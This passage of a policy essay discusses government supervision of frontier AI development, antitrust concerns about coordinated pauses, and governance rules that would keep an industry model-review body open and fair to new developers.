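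Government supervision deals with the antitrust problem more directly. Felstead writes that if a law required developers to stop at a specified capability, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, the Brookings scholar Tom Wheeler likewise wants to ensure that laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting this power in September, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, which the signatories of the ARI letter wanted to preserve.

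A delay required by law is no longer self-regulation, though, and having few firms then matters more for inspecting them than for reaching agreement. Supervision also gives officials opportunities to abuse their power. Fortune described the administration's restrictions in mid-2026 as having few rules and little transparency. A government that can block any model could favour one company over another, so it would need to publish its criteria and let developers appeal.

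Open membership protects new developers from exclusion, and this protection matters more as a body gains power. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Participation would later become a condition of selling in the United States. A new developer that could not get a prompt review would then be unable to sell its model there, however safe it was.

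Letting everyone join is not enough. In the plastic-conduit case, the steel interests won the vote because they could recruit as many members as they needed. An AI body could give each company one vote, count affiliated companies as one, and leave decisions about a particular model to people with no stake in it. It could also set a deadline for each review and charge small developers less. These rules would protect entrants without exempting them from the tests, so the body could still hold back a new competitor's model if it was dangerous.
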